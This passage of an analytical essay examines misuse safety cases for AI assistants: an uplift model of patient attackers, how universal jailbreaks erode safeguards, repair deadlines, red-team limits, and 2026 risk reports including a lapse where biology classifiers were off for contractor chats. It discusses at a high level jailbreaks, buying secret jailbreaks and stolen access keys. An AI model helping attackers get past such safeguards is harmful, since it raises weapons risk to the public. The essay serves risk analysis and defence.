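| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The one-month attackers give up before they get any help. The three-month attackers have one month left after beating the safeguards, so they do as well as one-month attackers with an unprotected assistant. The one-year attackers have ten months left, which gives them a 4% chance of success.

The unprotected assistant adds 0.73 expected successes (0.86 − 0.13), and the protected one adds 0.30 (0.43 − 0.13). The safeguards therefore remove about 59% of the added risk. The rest comes entirely from the ten most patient attackers, because the assistant no longer improves the chances of the other 90.

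If 20 attackers instead of 10 persisted for a year, and 50 instead of 60 gave up after a month, the remaining added risk would double. The number of very patient attackers is therefore the most important guess about the attackers' behaviour, and one of the hardest to check, since few people have ever tried to cause harm on this scale.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether it happens once or keeps recurring. Most of the delay from a universal jailbreak happens once, like the two months in the example. If attackers instead had to spend as long evading the safeguards as using the answers, the one-year attackers would get only six months of help. Linear interpolation between the figures in the table gives them a success rate of about 2.3%. The expected number of successes the assistant adds through them would fall from 0.30 to 0.13.

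The formula can also make the assistant look safer than it is. If the safeguards delayed attackers by six months, the three-month attackers would get no help, and the formula would put their chance of success at zero. But they would have had a 0.1% chance with no AI, so the formula implies that the assistant protects the public by wasting attackers' time. This happens because Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests however long these take. A cautious developer would assume that attackers who get nowhere stop using the assistant, and would never set p_post below p_none.

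To decide whether to release the assistant, the developer has to compare the expected deaths it would add each year with T, and a 59% reduction isn't enough to calculate that number. If each success killed 1,000 people on average, the protected assistant would add 300 expected deaths a year with 100 attempts a year, but three with one attempt. The percentage is the same in both cases because a and D cancel out, which makes it easier to defend than the number of deaths.

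### How long a repair can take

Clymer and colleagues use example inputs to simulate a worst case, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak after launch. Attackers start at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards stop working completely. Three months pass before the risk exceeds T, and the developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it acts in time.

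The risk rises gradually after a jailbreak appears because attackers still have to do the work. In the worked example, an attacker three months into an attempt has made as much progress as they would have made in one month with unprotected help. If the jailbreak appears at that point, a month later the attacker will have made as much progress as in two months with unprotected help.

In Schwartau's time rule, P is three months and R is one month here, so D has to be less than two months. The month for repairs starts when the developer notices the danger, which may be long after the jailbreak first appears. To notice it sooner, the imaginary developer keeps its red team working after release, searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would.

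The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. News of a working jailbreak might attract more attackers, although newcomers would still need time to succeed.

A more serious problem is that a repair can't take back the answers an attacker has already saved. Someone who asked 60 questions in a weekend would have 20 days' worth of help at three answers a day. The model excludes this by assuming that attackers gain nothing from extra answers. This is plausible for difficult laboratory work, where a novice may not know what to ask until an experiment fails. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. The company thinks attackers with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing help, but says it can't be confident about this.

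### Harms that need little time or few answers

The argument works best for a project that takes months and needs many answers, and badly for a harm that needs only a few. In the invented red-team results above, the first three answers took 90 hours to get. If three were enough, the safeguards would delay an attacker by about two weeks of full-time work instead of two months.

Fast harms pose a similar problem. The database thefts in the 2025 espionage campaign took hours, so a month's grace would be useless against thefts like these, and even a daily update would often come too late. Clymer and colleagues concede that a developer probably couldn't respond to such harms in time, and leave the problem to future work. For these harms, a developer has to rely more on blocking the answer in advance or limiting what an agent can do.

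Cyberattacks also take many forms, so a set of test requests can easily leave some out. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing one of the harmful tasks that the model is most likely to help with, such as writing malware that closely resembles ordinary software. If red-teamers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with harder ones. The developer would still need evidence or expert judgement that the chosen task is among the easiest to get help with.

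### How much to trust the numbers

Nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack next year or how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. If experts triple their best guesses for the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success, the estimated risk is 27 times as high, because the three are multiplied together.

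This is a good defence of using the model to compare safeguards or find the inputs that matter most, but a weaker defence of the top claim that the risk is below a particular number. If reasonable inputs put the risk anywhere from a tenth of T to ten times T, the developer hasn't shown that the assistant is safe enough. The calculation would still be useful because it would show the disagreement that a phrase such as "acceptable risk" hides.

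A second doubt concerns the red team. The safety case requires only that red-teamers be better than the average novice, and their hiring, payments and freedom to choose requests make it believable that they are. But a single expert can find a jailbreak and publish it for every novice to use. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by letting the red team search for published jailbreaks and continuing the test after release. This should work for jailbreaks that attackers share openly, but less well for those they keep private.

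The choice of red team can change the result. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks that Anthropic's bounty programme had missed, so a curve based only on that programme would have overstated how long the defence holds. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from the company's later disclosures that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are.

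Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who can't get help from one company's model could try another company's. If a rival already offered help as good as the unprotected assistant's, the uplift model's baseline in the worked example would be 0.86 expected successes instead of 0.13. Neither a protected nor an unprotected assistant would then add anything to the baseline. Other companies' failures would therefore make a dangerous model look acceptable, as they would on Anthropic's severity scale.

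Clymer and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, though they let the red team use other models. Anthropic's approach is better on this point. It assesses the risk that its models add to what other companies' models already pose, but also the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, which doesn't fall when a competitor is careless.

OpenAI also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it judges its safeguards, according to policy passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI promises to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and to share information to support the claim that they are stronger. This sets only a low minimum if the competitor has hardly any safeguards.

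### What developers published in 2026

Anthropic's February report comes fairly close to this kind of safety case in its section on known chemical and biological weapons. It identifies the attackers as individuals or small groups with modest resources. It assumes they would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, as Anthropic argued in a 2025 report on its safeguards. It also describes the safeguards, the evidence that they work and other ways an attacker might get help, such as buying a secret jailbreak or stealing a trusted customer's access key.

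However, the section sets no threshold T and does not estimate the number of attempts or how many would succeed. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Its nearest equivalent to a curve is a prediction from the company's earlier analysis that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Under that prediction, an attacker would have a working jailbreak on nine to 18 days of a 90-day project. At three useful answers a day, they would get 27 to 54 answers, which could be enough for someone who needs dozens. The actual record was better. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since it introduced its improved classifiers in May 2025, even though its bounty programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month and paid up to $45,000 for a new one.

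Anthropic also admits in the report that jailbreaks it learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, and that it was still working on the most recent one. It set no deadline like the month in Clymer and colleagues' example. It had also put less emphasis on offline monitoring, which looks for jailbreaks in past conversations, because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. It therefore relied more on bounty hunters, outside testers and firms that search the dark web to tell it when a jailbreak was in use.

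A much simpler failure had already gone unnoticed for months while the report was being written. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which the company disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 people, mostly contractors, who provided feedback for training. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and recording of flagged conversations. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors did not screen people well enough to stop even a low-level attacker.

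Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Even so, it changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

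This failure would have undermined the last claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, that the safeguards will stay in place. Their evidence is the developer's policy and the lack of outsiders likely to remove the safeguards, but at Anthropic, the company's own setting removed them. The gap lasted 11 months, whereas in the simulation a developer has less than two months to notice a problem. A red team attacking the public version of the model would not have found the gap, because the classifiers were working there. A developer also needs to check regularly that every route to the model has its intended safeguards.

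The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows the form of a safety case most closely in its section on misalignment, where the danger comes from the AI itself. That section rests on eight numbered claims, several of which are divided into smaller ones. The report does estimate probabilities for new kinds of biological weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives each well-resourced group a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use over a decade.

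Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per group over a decade. Ten such groups would produce the totals thezvi reports, from one in 20,000 to one in 50. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. thezvi considers even the highest too low, especially because weapons have escaped by accident before.

OpenAI's policy requires a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and details of how well those safeguards work. An internal group then decides whether they reduce the risk enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before companies continue training their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a power station.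 Its guidelines cover risks during training, not misuse by customers.

### Who checks the argument and sets the threshold

A developer that writes its own safety case has a commercial interest in the conclusion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research, along with non-public material. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). The criticism doesn't apply directly to the section on weapons, but it shows why a company's confidence in its own argument isn't enough. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now request an outside review of these reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so for the August edition.

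Reviewers also need to know what the risk ratings mean. thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which makes it hard to show that a rating is wrong. A rough calculation of expected cost illustrates how large a risk such words can cover. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. The highest estimate for new biological weapons, one in 50 over a decade, is about 0.2% a year. If AI accounted for a tenth of that risk, and an attack did only as much damage as COVID-19, the expected cost would be $3.2 billion a year.

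*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the choice of threshold needs public rules. Its list of ten gaps in AI regulation begins with the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and independent verification of safety claims is third. Both gaps matter for a safety case because the same evidence can support opposite decisions. In the version of the worked example with 300 expected deaths a year, a regulator with a threshold of 100 would reject the assistant, and one with a threshold of 500 would approve it.
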